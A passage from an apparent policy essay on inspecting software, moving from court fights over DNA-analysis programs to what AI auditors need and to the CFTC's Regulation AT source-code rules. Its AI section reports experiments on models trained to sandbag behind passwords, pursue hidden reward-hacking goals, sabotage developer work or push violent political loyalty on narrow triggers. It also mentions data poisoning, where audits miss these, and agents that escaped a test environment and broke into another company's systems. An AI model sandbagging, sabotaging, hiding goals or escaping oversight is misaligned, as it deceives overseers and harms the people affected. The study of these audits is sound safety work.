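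The government also pointed to 42 validation studies, eight of them peer-reviewed. Mark Perlin, TrueAllele's co-creator, helped write seven of those eight. Bove considered his co-authorship a matter for cross-examination and gave more weight to the papers' review by anonymous, independent scientists.

A 2014 study of casework in Virginia put TrueAllele's false-positive rate at 0.005%, or one in 20,000. The government's expert estimated the rate for human analysts at 2% to 6%. The expert estimated the chance of error at about one in 146 trillion for a ratio as high as Anderson's.

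The last figure is much weaker evidence than it sounds. It describes how rarely a coincidence would produce such a high ratio if the program works as intended, so it does not account for coding errors. It is not a count of observed mistakes, since nobody has run 146 trillion comparisons. The Virginia figure is more useful because it comes from actual comparisons, although Perlin led that study too.

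The defence's error estimate was also weak. Its expert cited an industry average of six errors per thousand lines of code, which would mean about 1,000 errors in TrueAllele's roughly 170,000 lines. But most programming errors never affect a result, and the defence did not connect the average to TrueAllele. One of its experts had seen TrueAllele's code under a protective order in an earlier case, but identified no specific problem at Anderson's hearing.

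The best evidence for TrueAllele in this case was probably Cybergenetics' test of the same DNA profiles on five programs written by others, all of which gave similar ratios. Five unrelated programs are unlikely to repeat an error in TrueAllele's code, so the comparison helps show whether TrueAllele carried out its method correctly on the disputed sample. The evidence would have been stronger if someone other than Cybergenetics had run the test. The programs could also share a mistaken assumption about DNA, but reading TrueAllele's code would not necessarily reveal that either.

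Two methods may disagree without either being in error. In an older Pennsylvania case, TrueAllele gave a ratio of 189 billion where another method gave 13,000. One of the Pickett briefs presented this as a conflict between competing programs, but the STRmix team pointed out that the lower figure came from an older manual technique that ignored the heights of the peaks. Ignoring them in the gun example would reduce the ratio from 42 to 20.

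Anderson's appeal settled less about access than it may seem. Bove stressed that a reliability hearing is not a way to obtain evidence from the other side, and that prosecutors have separate duties to disclose it. A court can let a jury hear a program's results without deciding whether a regulator should examine the program.

### A code review that found no bugs

New Jersey prosecutors charged Paul Caneiro with murdering four members of his family in 2018. Two laboratories had analysed DNA from the case with STRmix versions 2.5.11 and 2.8.0. Caneiro's experts could inspect the source code of both versions, and his lawyers then asked the trial judge, Marc Lemieux, to exclude the results. After twelve days of testimony and argument, the judge admitted them in a 212-page ruling (Lemieux (2025), in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*).

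Adams spent three days on version 2.5.11 in November 2022. He could not get the program running from the code, so he could not watch it process a sample or confirm that it was the version the laboratory had used. Paul Martin, a computer scientist, read both that version and version 2.8.0 and called the code "quite good", though he examined only some parts closely and was not looking for bugs. Neither man found a bug, but Martin noticed that version 2.8.0 had a safeguard against numbers too large for the space allotted to them, which version 2.5.11 lacked.

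Lerer argued for the defence that this proved little, because neither expert had been able to step through the program as it ran. Lemieux blamed the defence for these limits. Adams had not told STRmix's developers that he was stuck, and he did not try again in the eight months before he filed his report. Martin asked the developers for help and received it. He did not run the code because his assignment did not include that.

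Lerer had argued before the ruling that it did not matter whose fault the limits were. As a point about evidence this is right, because a review is equally incomplete whoever limited it. Lemieux agreed that surviving a code review does not show that a program is reliable, only that the reviewers found no proof that it is not. He also had to decide what followed when a party had a fair chance to find errors and found none, and he was entitled to treat the claim that bugs must exist as speculation.

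The defence's main argument was that STRmix needed independent verification and validation, a process that software engineers use for aircraft and medical devices. People with no stake in the product check that the program does what its written requirements say (verification) and that it meets its users' needs (validation). The defence's three software experts agreed that STRmix had not gone through this process. Its developers had written the requirements only after building the program, in response to Adams's criticism that they had none. Verification and validation can take up to half the cost of building a program, and Lerer said that the public defender could not spend so much on one case.

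Lemieux declined to require it. He wrote that no regulation treats STRmix as safety-critical software, and that a faulty DNA result does not cause immediate harm, as a faulty autopilot can, because a jury first hears the evidence and the defence can challenge it. He also thought the engineers had mostly criticised STRmix's paperwork and the order in which its makers did things, without showing that it gave wrong answers.

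The criticism of the engineers is fair but limited. The argument about juries is less convincing when the problem is a coding error. Cross-examination can reveal that a sample was small or that an analyst made a doubtful choice, but a lawyer cannot ask about a fault that nobody has found, and a jury cannot tell that a ratio of 50 should have been 42.

### Who ran the studies, and on what

The courts relied heavily on studies by people with an interest in the result. Lemieux counted more than a hundred published articles on STRmix, of which 95 had at least one of its principal developers as an author and 17 had none. He considered blind peer review a sufficient check. Peer review can expose weak reasoning or a badly designed test, but reviewers do not normally rerun the program. As Martin testified, publishing a mathematical model also does not show whether the code follows it.

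The laboratories' own tests are a better answer. Before using STRmix on real cases, a laboratory has to test it on mixtures its staff have made from known people's DNA. One published study combined results from 31 laboratories on 2,825 mixtures. Lerer objected that laboratories that have bought the program want it to succeed. Lemieux replied that the laboratories' scientists do not gain from a faulty tool. Both points have some force, but if the program often gave badly wrong answers, it would be hard for dozens of laboratories to miss them.

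The developers published their main study in 2016, and it did not cover either version in Caneiro's case. Lemieux accepted their evidence that they had tested each later version but had not published the results because journal editors want something new. An inspector should ask to see those results.

The samples in the case raised a harder problem because the possible contributors were related. Relatives share alleles, so a man whose brother left DNA on an object may get a ratio well above 1 without having touched it. Bode Technology, the private laboratory that used version 2.5.11, had not directly studied mixtures of relatives and warned in its procedures that such mixtures might be unsuitable for interpretation. The State Police laboratory had included some relatives in its tests. Lemieux concluded that the mixtures in the case did not involve the most difficult combinations, and left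 the remaining doubts to cross-examination.

He was especially impressed that STRmix and a manual analysis of DNA from a pair of jeans pointed to the same person. "It is hard to imagine a better way" to show reliability, he wrote. But an analyst can check STRmix by hand only when the DNA is clear enough to read by hand. Agreement on a clear sample is limited evidence of how STRmix performs on a faint one, and the county prosecutor's office had sent samples to Bode because the State Police laboratory had been unable to analyse them.

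An average error rate can hide higher rates for some kinds of sample. One independent study found that STRmix gave a likelihood ratio above 1 to 1.35% of people who had not contributed DNA to the sample, but to 2.76% for four-person mixtures. Such a result is not always a fault, since some people match by coincidence. An inspector should therefore ask for results on the kind of sample at issue and ask how high the mistaken ratios were.

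### Rare faults

Studies on known samples do test STRmix's software, because every such study runs the code and a gross error would show up. Mats Heimdahl, another of Caneiro's experts, therefore overstated his case when he argued that they test only the science behind it. His stronger point was that software can fail abruptly. A crane that has lifted 100 pounds can lift 10, but a program that has handled a thousand boats may still fail on the first red one if nobody programmed it to expect that colour.

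The Queensland error gives a sense of the numbers. When the STRmix team looked for it in more than 20,000 cases from South Australia and New Zealand, they found 22 instances, or about one in 900. If a fault appears at random at that rate, the chance that a study of n samples never triggers it is:

(1 − 22 ÷ 20,000)ⁿ

One part of Bode's validation study used 55 mixtures, and a study of that size would have a 94% chance of never triggering the fault. With 2,825 mixtures, as in the study of 31 laboratories, that chance falls to about 4%. Large studies can therefore trigger fairly rare faults, if their samples are varied enough to include the conditions that cause them.

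The testers would then have to notice the fault. Many studies mainly check whether true contributors get a ratio above 1 and other people do not, so a fault that turned a ratio of 42 into 50 would pass. A better check is to count how many non-contributors get high ratios, because a sound program should give a ratio of x or more to at most about one in x of them. If researchers compared a mixture with 100,000 non-contributors, no more than about 10 should get a ratio above 10,000. If 200 did, the program's ratios would be too high. This check finds errors that consistently inflate the ratio but could easily miss one that affects a few samples slightly.

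According to the developers' 2021 account, people found most of the 14 coding errors in STRmix by recalculating intermediate steps, not by noticing a wrong final answer. Some of the errors did surface during validation work, but the account does not support Lemieux's claim that testing on known samples had uncovered every coding error found so far. Lemieux himself described how a Californian criminologist found three errors by recalculating steps. These checks are possible because STRmix writes out the steps of its calculations. Nobody could redo by hand everything it does for one sample, but a second program could repeat much of it.

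For an inspector worried about honest mistakes, this may well be the best place to start. It requires a published method and a record of the intermediate results, which the maker can usually provide without giving up its code. The inspector can also ask how much of the code the maker's tests run. John Buckleton, one of STRmix's creators, put the share at 85%. Adams and Martin saw no basis for the figure and said it would be easy to document.

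Code review is most useful for questions that validation studies leave unanswered. It can reveal a change made after validation, as it did with FST, or an error that appears only in unusual circumstances, as with the Alcotest's third breath sample. It works better when the reviewers can run the program and know what they are looking for. If they read the code for three days with no particular suspicion and report no bugs, that provides little reassurance.

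A court deciding one case may reasonably accept good validation studies without reviewing the code, particularly if independent programs agree on the sample in dispute. A regulator approving a program for thousands of cases has more reason to insist on independent verification, because it would pay for the work only once per version, and an undetected error could affect many more people.

Benchmark results for AI models are similar validation studies, in which someone gives a finished model questions with known answers and reports the score. An inspector should ask whether the developer ran the test, whether the model had the same instructions and tools as the product customers use, and whether the questions resemble its intended work. Rare failures matter even more for AI models because they are used so heavily. A model that does something dangerous in one conversation in 10,000 has about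 a 90% chance of completing a 1,000-question test without doing it, but would do it about 100 times in a million conversations. The inspector also cannot use the method that exposed most of STRmix's errors. A criminologist could recalculate a step in STRmix because its developers had published the formulas, but nobody has a formula for what the numbers inside a language model should be.

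## Choosing what to inspect in an AI model

An inspector who decides that benchmark scores are not enough has to tell the developer what else to provide. In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued that inspectors should ask for a great deal. At the time, outside audits of leading models relied mainly on outputs. Because a language model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, testing outputs can show that a failure exists, but not that there are none.

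Access to a model's internals makes the search for failures more efficient. With gradients, a program can adjust an input step by step towards one that produces a bad answer, instead of guessing. Some of the resulting inputs look like gibberish that no human tester would think of typing. Testers without access get some of this benefit too, because gibberish that researchers found using openly published models also produced bad answers from GPT-4 and Claude 2.

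When Google lobbied the European Union over a draft of the AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. That claim is reasonable for the code alone, but it does not show that testing inputs and outputs is enough.

Casper and colleagues mostly surveyed what each kind of access makes possible. They did not compare how much teams found when given different access to the same model. Other researchers have since made that comparison, with mixed results.

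### What an inspector could request

| Request | Question it can answer | How an examiner uses it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs without safety filters | What would the model do if the filters failed? | Asks the same questions with and without the filters | Anything that the questions do not bring out |
| Weights and internal activity | Does the model represent something that it does not say? | Compares its activity with known examples, or uses gradients to search for failures | Whether the model acts on what it represents |
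| Permission to fine-tune (train further) | Can the model do more than its scores suggest? Could someone undo its safety training? | Trains a copy on a few examples and repeats the test | Why the model scored lower before |
| Training code and data records | Where did a behaviour come from, and could someone have planted it? | Searches the data for examples of the behaviour | What the model learned from data that looks harmless |
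| Internal test results | What has the developer found, and what did it do about it? | Repeats doubtful tests and adds missing ones | Problems that the developer did not look for or left out |
| Deployment logs | What does the model do for real users? | Looks for incidents and builds tests from real tasks | Behaviour that has not happened yet |

A request for a model's "outputs" should be specific, because the word can mean several things. Besides sending messages, an inspector may want to write the first words of the model's answer and let the model continue, which researchers call prefilling. The inspector could also have the model write the user's next message or continue a plain text outside a conversation. These last three methods do not require access to the model's internals, but ordinary chat products often do not offer them.

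Training code is useful partly because it saves inspectors time. Casper and colleagues note that developers may spend weeks or months finding settings that make fine-tuning work, and an inspector starting from nothing could spend the whole inspection looking for them.

### Anthropic's 2025 exercise

In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Three of the teams found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). The fourth team, which could only send inputs and read outputs, did not (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*).

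This supports Casper and colleagues, but only one team worked without the weights. That team also lacked the training data, so the result does not show which of the two it needed.

Unlike a human team that has learned the answer, AI agents can repeat such an exercise from scratch. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that investigated the same model using conversation, a search of the training data, and tools for reading internal activity. In one investigation, the agent found signs in the internal activity that the model recommended bottled water too often. It then asked for advice about a trip to Switzerland, and the model told it to pack bottled water. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and many agents pooling their findings did so in 42%. Success depended heavily on both the data search and the tools for reading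 internal activity. Anthropic had also used this model while developing the agent, so success rates may be lower on an unfamiliar model.

### Reading internal activity for a concept

A larger exercise tested whether a team that had the models' weights could detect sandbagging, which means scoring below one's real ability on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models and another tried to identify which ones were sandbagging. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI, and Anthropic.

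Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on most tests unless its input began with a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. The other three were harmless, but the first team had given two of them odd habits to mislead the investigators. Baobab, for example, used too many double negatives.

In the first phase the investigators had 160 person-hours. They could read the models' internal activity but not train the models or compute gradients. One of their methods was a probe, a small program that estimates from internal activity whether a concept is present. They built it as follows:

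1. They told the model to play either an honest or a dishonest character and gave it true and false statements.
2. They recorded the activity at one layer, which is a long list of numbers for each word or part of a word.
3. They fitted a multiplier for each number, so that the weighted total was high for the dishonest examples and low for the honest ones.
4. They applied the same multipliers to the model's activity during the real tests and averaged the totals over each answer.
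5. They compared the results with the model's scores in ordinary conversation, because some models score higher than others on everything.

Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers, which were (4, 1) and (5, 2) in two dishonest examples and (1, 3) and (2, 4) in two honest ones. Subtracting the second number from the first would give 3 for each dishonest example and −2 for each honest one. A new answer with activity (4, 2) would score 2, much closer to the dishonest examples' score.

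The probe worked on Cedar, which scored high on many tests. But the investigators did not trust the probe, partly because Baobab's double negatives also triggered it and they had no good way to correct for this. They relied more on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, and misjudged four of the five models. They even concluded that Cedar was the only one fit for release.

As a precaution worth copying, they told each model to underperform on purpose and checked whether its probe's score rose. The score did not rise for Oak, so they rightly ignored Oak's probe.

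Goyal and colleagues found a more general weakness when they trained probes to recognise lies by four openly available language models. The probes scored 0.99 on average on the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds, where guessing would score 0.5. The probes may have partly learned to recognise when the model had instructions to lie. Training on more examples sometimes worsened their results on new lies.

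The same study suggests that an inspector may not need every layer. The lie detector scored 0.92 using 100 labelled replies and the activity from one layer, compared with 0.90 using 3,000 labelled replies and no internal activity. Adding more layers helped little. For a question like this, a developer could provide recordings from one layer without handing over the weights.

A probe can detect only a concept the inspector has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe the model's internal activity as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very long list. Researchers or another AI model then label each feature based on the texts that activate it. An inspector can read through the active features without suspecting anything in particular beforehand.

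After the exercise, Taylor and colleagues compared the activity of Cedar's features during tests and in ordinary conversation. A feature labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information" was more active during tests. But in the original, unaltered model, the most active feature during tests concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model had not refused anything. An inspector could easily have mistaken that feature's activity for evidence of sandbagging.

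Casper and colleagues hope that such methods can also show that something is absent. If no probe could detect a user's politics in a model's internal activity, that would be better evidence than any sample of its answers that the model does not flatter users' political views. The reasoning is sound but will rarely help, because a model that has just read "I am a conservative" will usually represent that fact whether or not it flatters anyone.

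### Fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities

In the second phase, the investigators had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They chose a question a model had struggled with, obtained a correct worked answer from a stronger model, and trained the first model on that single answer many times. They then repeated the whole test. One example can teach a model very little chemistry or programming, so a large improvement suggests that the model already had the ability.

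This exposed Cedar's sandbagging, and the investigators raised their estimate of the chance that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. In every case, training brought Cedar's score above the level that the password unlocked.

The investigators correctly suspected the model Oak in the first phase, but later mistakenly cleared it. They ran out of time before they could train it on a hacking challenge, and training it on other subjects did not improve its hacking score. Taylor and colleagues later found that training it on one worked hacking challenge would have raised the score by about 35 percentage points. An inspector therefore needs worked examples of the same kind of task as the one in doubt. For a dangerous ability, this may mean writing a correct answer to a dangerous question.

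A higher score after fine-tuning does not prove that a model was sandbagging. Baobab, a harmless model, gained 10 points on a science test. Oak gained 35 points, which overstated its hidden ability, since its password unlocked only 13. Taylor and colleagues recommend using fine-tuning mainly to find out what a model can do, which is easier than determining whether it was holding back.

Even this may be harder with a real sandbagger. Researchers trained Cedar and Oak to underperform automatically, but a model that underperformed to achieve some goal might do well whenever it recognised that it was being trained, and still underperform elsewhere.

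### Where testing outputs did as well

Other experiments are less favourable to white-box access. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying knowledge of it. One gave advice suited to a woman but, when asked, denied knowing the user's gender. An AI auditor then tried to guess the secret using various tools.

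Reading the model's internal activity helped, but prefilling, in which the researchers began the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:", helped more. The model often finished the sentence. Prefilling methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for two of the three kinds of secret. One reason they did better is that a model can refuse a question without calling up the secret, which leaves nothing for the other tools to find.

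In a much larger comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the behaviour at the end of each attempt. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with conversation alone and in 58% with the best black-box tool, in which another model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue.

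No white-box tool did as well overall. Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%, because the model then confessed to faults it did not have. Learned features raised the agent's successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16 on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, but two black-box tools reached 15 in 16.

The agent was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it often ignored its tools or misread their output. A skilled person with more time might get more from the internals. On the hardest group of models, however, no tool of either kind improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

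*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes another case in which outputs were enough. Anthropic researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated tester held about 2,100 conversations, and a researcher who reviewed the results correctly classified all five models within two hours. The tester's summaries and average scores had exposed only one saboteur, because thousands of other conversations obscured the worst ones. An inspector who receives test results should therefore ask for the transcripts as well as the averages.

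This was an easy test, because nobody had trained the saboteur models to hide. One wrote in its reasoning that its goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The models misbehaved mainly in Anthropic's own work and similar programming tasks, and the testers knew what that work looked like. An outsider would probably need deployment logs, or at least some sample tasks, to know which situations to test.

### A behaviour with a rare trigger

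Black-box methods did much worse when a behaviour appeared only in narrow circumstances. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit this politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. This happened in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most one in 40 similar conversations without the trigger.

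The auditors used direct questions, prefilling and other black-box techniques. They found nothing unless they knew which politician the model favoured, even if they knew what kind of user would trigger the behaviour. With the name, their best technique worked in 17% of attempts on one model and less often on the others.

Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger gave another AI model 100 random training conversations and asked it to rate how concerning each was. It picked out harmful examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though it raised more false alarms at that level.

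The rarer the harmful examples, the larger the sample an inspector needs. If 3% of the data is harmful, a random sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one harmful example. If 0.1% is harmful, the chance falls to about 10%. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which around 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of up to 13 billion weights, so an inspector worried about tampering should ask to search all the data. Even a complete search could miss something, because other researchers have passed traits to a model through data that looked harmless.

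Lamerton and Roger did not test white-box methods, so their study does not show whether reading the model's internals would have worked. In all these experiments, the researchers planted the flaw themselves, usually with brief extra training. This can leave unusually clear traces in a model's activity, so white-box tools may do worse on flaws that arise during ordinary training.

Goyal and colleagues found that the most useful kind of access depends on the question an auditor wants to answer. They tested small programs that sort cases into two classes, like the bank's loan-screening model. For measuring whether such a program treated two groups differently, extra queries helped far more than seeing the internals, because the measure is a difference between average outputs. The internals mattered when a dishonest developer might be swapping the program's real output for its output on another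 input. In that case, an auditor who saw only the final decisions could do no better than guess, and seeing internal activity improved the results.

### What outside evaluators receive

Outside evaluators often have to rely on outputs alone, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* describes companies as becoming more restrictive as they compete.

The terms of an outside investigation can be narrow even after a serious incident. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation, in August 2026, was by three researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public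 information from their report.

At eight hours a day, this comes to 144 person-hours, slightly less than the sandbagging investigators had in their first phase. Records of the agents' actions may be enough to establish what happened, but an investigator would need to run the model to find out whether it would do the same thing again.

Some developers are instead trying to let evaluators work inside the company, where they see much more than outsiders do. Anthropic announced an arrangement of this kind with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026. Goyal and colleagues caution that such evaluators may be less independent than outsiders with limited access.

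### A request for one concern

Suppose that a developer reports that its new model solves 20 out of 100 hacking challenges. Its safety policy requires stronger safeguards at 50. An inspector suspects that the model can do better than its score and wants to know whether it could reach 50. A reasonable request would be:

- the full transcripts of the developer's hacking tests, with the instructions and tools that the model had
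- the ability to run the same model on hacking challenges without safety filters, and to prefill its answers
- a service that fine-tunes a copy on the inspector's examples, on the developer's computers and with training settings that the developer knows to work
- the same service for an older model that both sides agree is poor at hacking
- enough computing power to repeat the tests

The inspector does not need a copy of the weights, the training data, the source code or users' conversations. The model's internal activity might offer clues about sandbagging, but it would not show how many challenges the model can solve.

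The inspector should begin with the transcripts, which might show that the model ran out of time or lacked an obvious tool. If better instructions and prefilling raise the score to 50, the inspector doesn't need to go further. Otherwise, the inspector can fine-tune a copy on one solved challenge, then on a few more, and test it on different ones so that it can't succeed by repeating the solutions it was trained on. In the sandbagging exercise, some models became almost unbeatable at noughts and crosses after one example because the opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves.

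If the new model then solves 60 challenges and the older one improves only from 18 to 22, the examples probably did not teach the skill from scratch. The developer should apply the stronger safeguards, whether the new model had been sandbagging or only needed some practice. If the new model solves only 24, the result supports the developer's score but does not prove it, because the examples may have been poor or the model may have resisted the training.

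If a developer refuses to let an outsider fine-tune its model, it could run the training itself on the inspector's examples, a substitute of the kind that Cen and colleagues favour. The inspector would still need to test the resulting copy directly rather than rely on the developer's account of how it performed.

An inspector who suspected that someone had deliberately trained the model to score badly would be justified in requesting more. They would need the training data and code, because fine-tuning can show that a model can do better than it scored, but not who made it underperform.

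## Writing the legal power to demand access

A developer can refuse even a reasonable request for access unless the law requires it to comply. The CFTC drafted such a requirement for trading software in 2015, revised it in 2016 and abandoned it in 2020. Neither draft gave firms a set procedure for challenging a demand for source code before a judge, and much of the argument was about that omission.

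### How Regulation AT began

In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, the prices of stock-index futures and many other US share-based products plunged and recovered extraordinarily quickly. Staff from the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, investigated and concluded that one large automated sell order can cause extreme price movements in a market under stress, especially if the program placing it ignores the price. Knight Capital's loss followed in 2012, and in 2013 the CFTC asked the public how it should control the risks of automated trading.

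In November 2015 the commissioners voted unanimously to propose Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. Most of it concerned safeguards such as limits on the size and frequency of orders. It also required trading firms to keep a "source code repository" holding all the code they used in live trading, with a record of who made each important change, when, and why. Commission staff could inspect the repository on the same terms as ordinary business records.

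The CFTC received 54 comment letters, many of which objected to the source-code clause. Some traders seem to have thought that the government planned to collect every firm's code in one place. The CFTC (2016) denied ever intending this in its revised proposal, but the 2015 draft had used the unfortunate word "repository" and had not defined "source code". One commenter speculated that if a trader built an algorithm in an Excel spreadsheet, Microsoft might have to let the government inspect Excel's code.

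CFTC staff held a public roundtable in June 2016. The agenda, *Staff Roundtable on Elements of Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), set aside 50 minutes at the end of the day for source code. Commissioner Giancarlo, among the sharpest critics, used his *Opening Statement of Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo before the CFTC Staff Roundtable* (2016) to call the clause the most unsettling part of the proposal. Another 19 letters arrived after the roundtable, all expressing concern about the regulation.

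On November 4, 2016, the commission approved a revised draft by two votes to one. Chairman Timothy Massad and Sharon Bowen voted for it, and Giancarlo, the only Republican, voted against.

### Three routes to the same code

The 2015 draft relied on ordinary record inspection. The 2016 draft replaced this with a special call and left the commission's subpoena power unchanged.

| | Ordinary record inspection (2015 draft) | Special call (2016 draft) | Subpoena (existing law) |
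|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves it? | Staff | A majority of the commissioners | A majority of the commissioners |
| What triggers it? | Nothing in particular | Nothing in the rule itself; the commission gave unusual trading and market disruptions as examples | Usually an investigation of a possible violation |
| Can the firm contest it first? | No set procedure; the commission can sue a firm that refuses | No set procedure | Yes, before a judge |
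| What protects the material? | General confidentiality law | The same law, plus handling terms that staff could choose | The same law, plus any limits that the firm wins |

Ordinary inspections are based on a statute that requires registered firms to keep their records open to any representative of the commission. Staff usually start by contacting the trader, and most traders hand over what the staff request.

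For years, surveillance staff had issued special calls on their own authority to obtain information about trading. For source code, the commissioners would have had to vote on each call. The director of the Division of Market Oversight could then have decided how the firm should deliver the material, and the firm would have had to produce it promptly and at its own expense.

The CFTC named three ways in which the division might handle the code:

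- inspect it at the firm's premises
- receive it on secure storage media or on computers with no network connection
- transfer it to the commission's own secure systems, with controlled access

These options carry quite different risks. The firm keeps custody of its code if inspectors read it at the firm's premises, but if the commission copies the code to its own systems, the firm depends on the commission's security for as long as the copy exists. The options appeared only in the explanatory notice, as things the division "could" specify, so a firm could not know in advance which would apply.

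The general confidentiality law forbids the commission from releasing trade secrets, and an employee who discloses one can go to prison. That penalty deters leaks by employees but does little to protect the secrets from hackers.

Judges do not apply a very demanding standard to subpoenas, because the commission may gather anything "reasonably relevant" to an inquiry within its authority, as Giancarlo acknowledged. A firm would therefore probably have more success narrowing a subpoena or obtaining better handling terms than defeating it.

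### What firms had to keep

The 2016 draft applied to firms that traded at least 20,000 contracts a day on average over six months. The commission expected about 120 firms to qualify. A new section, 1.84, required them to keep the source code, records of important changes to it, and logs of what the trading system did, all in their original format for five years.

This time the commission included a broad definition of source code. The definition covered scripts, formulas, logic built into chips, configuration files, and the parameters that a firm enters into its system, but not the code of general tools such as Excel.

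Parameters matter because the same code can behave differently with different numbers. For example, a hypothetical program might sell Q contracts whenever the price falls by more than X% in a minute. With X at 2 and Q at 10, it would trade rarely and in small amounts, but with X at 0.1 and Q at 500, it might help cause a crash. An inspector who had only the code could not tell the two cases apart, just as Bosch's code alone would not have revealed Volkswagen's cheating.

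Traders pointed out at the roundtable and in their letters that even the code and the parameters would not explain an event. Suppose the program, set to 2% and 10 contracts, sold 500 contracts on a morning when the market hardly moved. An inspector could work out that the rule had fired 50 times, but not why. A faulty data feed might have reported false prices, or someone might have changed X and changed it back an hour later. A log of the prices received, the settings in force and the orders sent could settle the question. The commission agreed and added logs to the draft.

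However, firms had to keep change records and logs only if they already produced them in the ordinary course of business. The commission expected the logs to be at least as detailed as the audit trails that exchanges require from traders with direct access. But the rule set no minimum, so a firm with poor logs could have complied and still been unable to explain what its program had done.

The 2016 draft's rules for licensed software were worse. Many firms trade with programs they license from a supplier, and one supplier, Trading Technologies, told the roundtable that it did not let customers see its code. The draft still made the trading firm responsible for producing the supplier's code on demand, and the firm would be in breach if the supplier refused.

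### The case for access without a subpoena

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, considered the source-code clause the most important part of the 2015 proposal. It argued that regulators needed the code to investigate disruptions because they could not reconstruct a manipulative program from market data alone. For example, a program that places 1,000 orders and cancels 990 may be illegally creating a false impression of demand, or it may be withdrawing its offers each time the price moves. The orders could look much the same in both cases, but the code would help regulators tell them apart.

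Massad mainly argued for treating human and automated traders equally. More than 70% of futures trading was automated by then. When a human trader's behaviour looked odd, staff could ask for emails and recordings of phone calls in which the trader had discussed the strategy. An automated trader's strategy is in the code, and Massad did not think anyone should be able to "hide behind their machines". He told the November meeting that staff would first talk to the firm and look at its order messages, and would ask for code only if they still had doubts.

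He also explained why a subpoena was a poor fit for this work, according to *Big dust-up at Reg AT hearing* (2016), an account of the meeting in the trade newsletter The Risk Desk. A subpoena suggests that the firm has done something wrong, so many firms dislike receiving one. The special call would have let the commission ask what had happened without accusing anyone, which would have suited honest mistakes like Knight Capital's.

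The evidence of need was thin, however. Under questioning from Giancarlo, staff confirmed that the Division of Market Oversight had never sought source code. Only the enforcement division had, by subpoena. Regulators had also published their findings on the flash crash within five months, using their existing powers. But the Division of Market Oversight may have been unsure whether its powers covered code, and staff said the proposal was partly meant to clarify this.

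The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, objected to a "repository" but agreed with the commission that firms should preserve their code and produce it when appropriate. They mainly disagreed about what the commission had to do to get the code.

### Giancarlo's dissent and the replies

Giancarlo stressed that the commission could already obtain code by subpoena. He saw the issue as "whether the owners of source code have any say in the matter". A firm can challenge a subpoena's scope, timing and manner, or claim that some of the material is privileged. Giancarlo argued that taking away these ways to object would violate the constitutional rights to due process and to freedom from unreasonable searches. He also noted that the draft did not stop market oversight staff from passing the code to the enforcement division, which could then avoid subpoenas whenever it liked.

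Staff replied that source code was a record like any other, and Massad added that requiring a vote gave it more protection than other records received. These replies do not really answer the objection. A vote can restrain overeager staff, but the commissioners run the agency that wants the code, so a firm that thinks they have asked for too much needs someone else to decide.

The two men also disagreed about what kind of record code is. Giancarlo said that a firm's code, unlike its records of old trades, shows what it will do. Massad answered that firms change their code all the time, so inspectors would see a saved version that showed what the firm had done in the past. Both were partly right. Inspectors would want the old version, but the firm would probably still be using much of it, and a leak could hurt the firm far more than a leak of last year's trades. That risk is a good reason to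 set strict rules for handling code, but not to exempt it from inspection.

Giancarlo argued that the special call would be no faster than a subpoena because both required a vote. He had told the roundtable that the commission dealt with subpoena requests promptly, and that if it expected to read millions of lines of code during a crisis, it had bigger problems. Both did require a vote, but a firm can delay a subpoena after the vote by contesting it. The special call would have avoided that delay by removing the firm's chance to object, so a drafter can't save that time and also keep the chance to object.

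Giancarlo's complaint about security was the most practical. He listed recent breaches at federal agencies, including the theft of 21.5 million personnel records from the government's personnel office. A former employee of a banking regulator had copied thousands of files onto two thumb drives and could not find the drives when the agency asked for them. He wanted the rule itself to require, for example, that inspectors read code only at the owner's premises or on computers without an internet connection, and return it afterwards.

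These terms were close to the handling options in the commission's own notice, and Massad had suggested using an unconnected computer in a secure room. But Giancarlo wanted a binding promise. When he asked why the draft did not require the commission to return or destroy the code, staff said the commission could consider further protections. According to a law firm's summary in The Risk Desk, Massad and Giancarlo both seemed open to limiting where and for how long the commission could review code. Another draft could probably have resolved this objection.

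### Demands for source code in other countries

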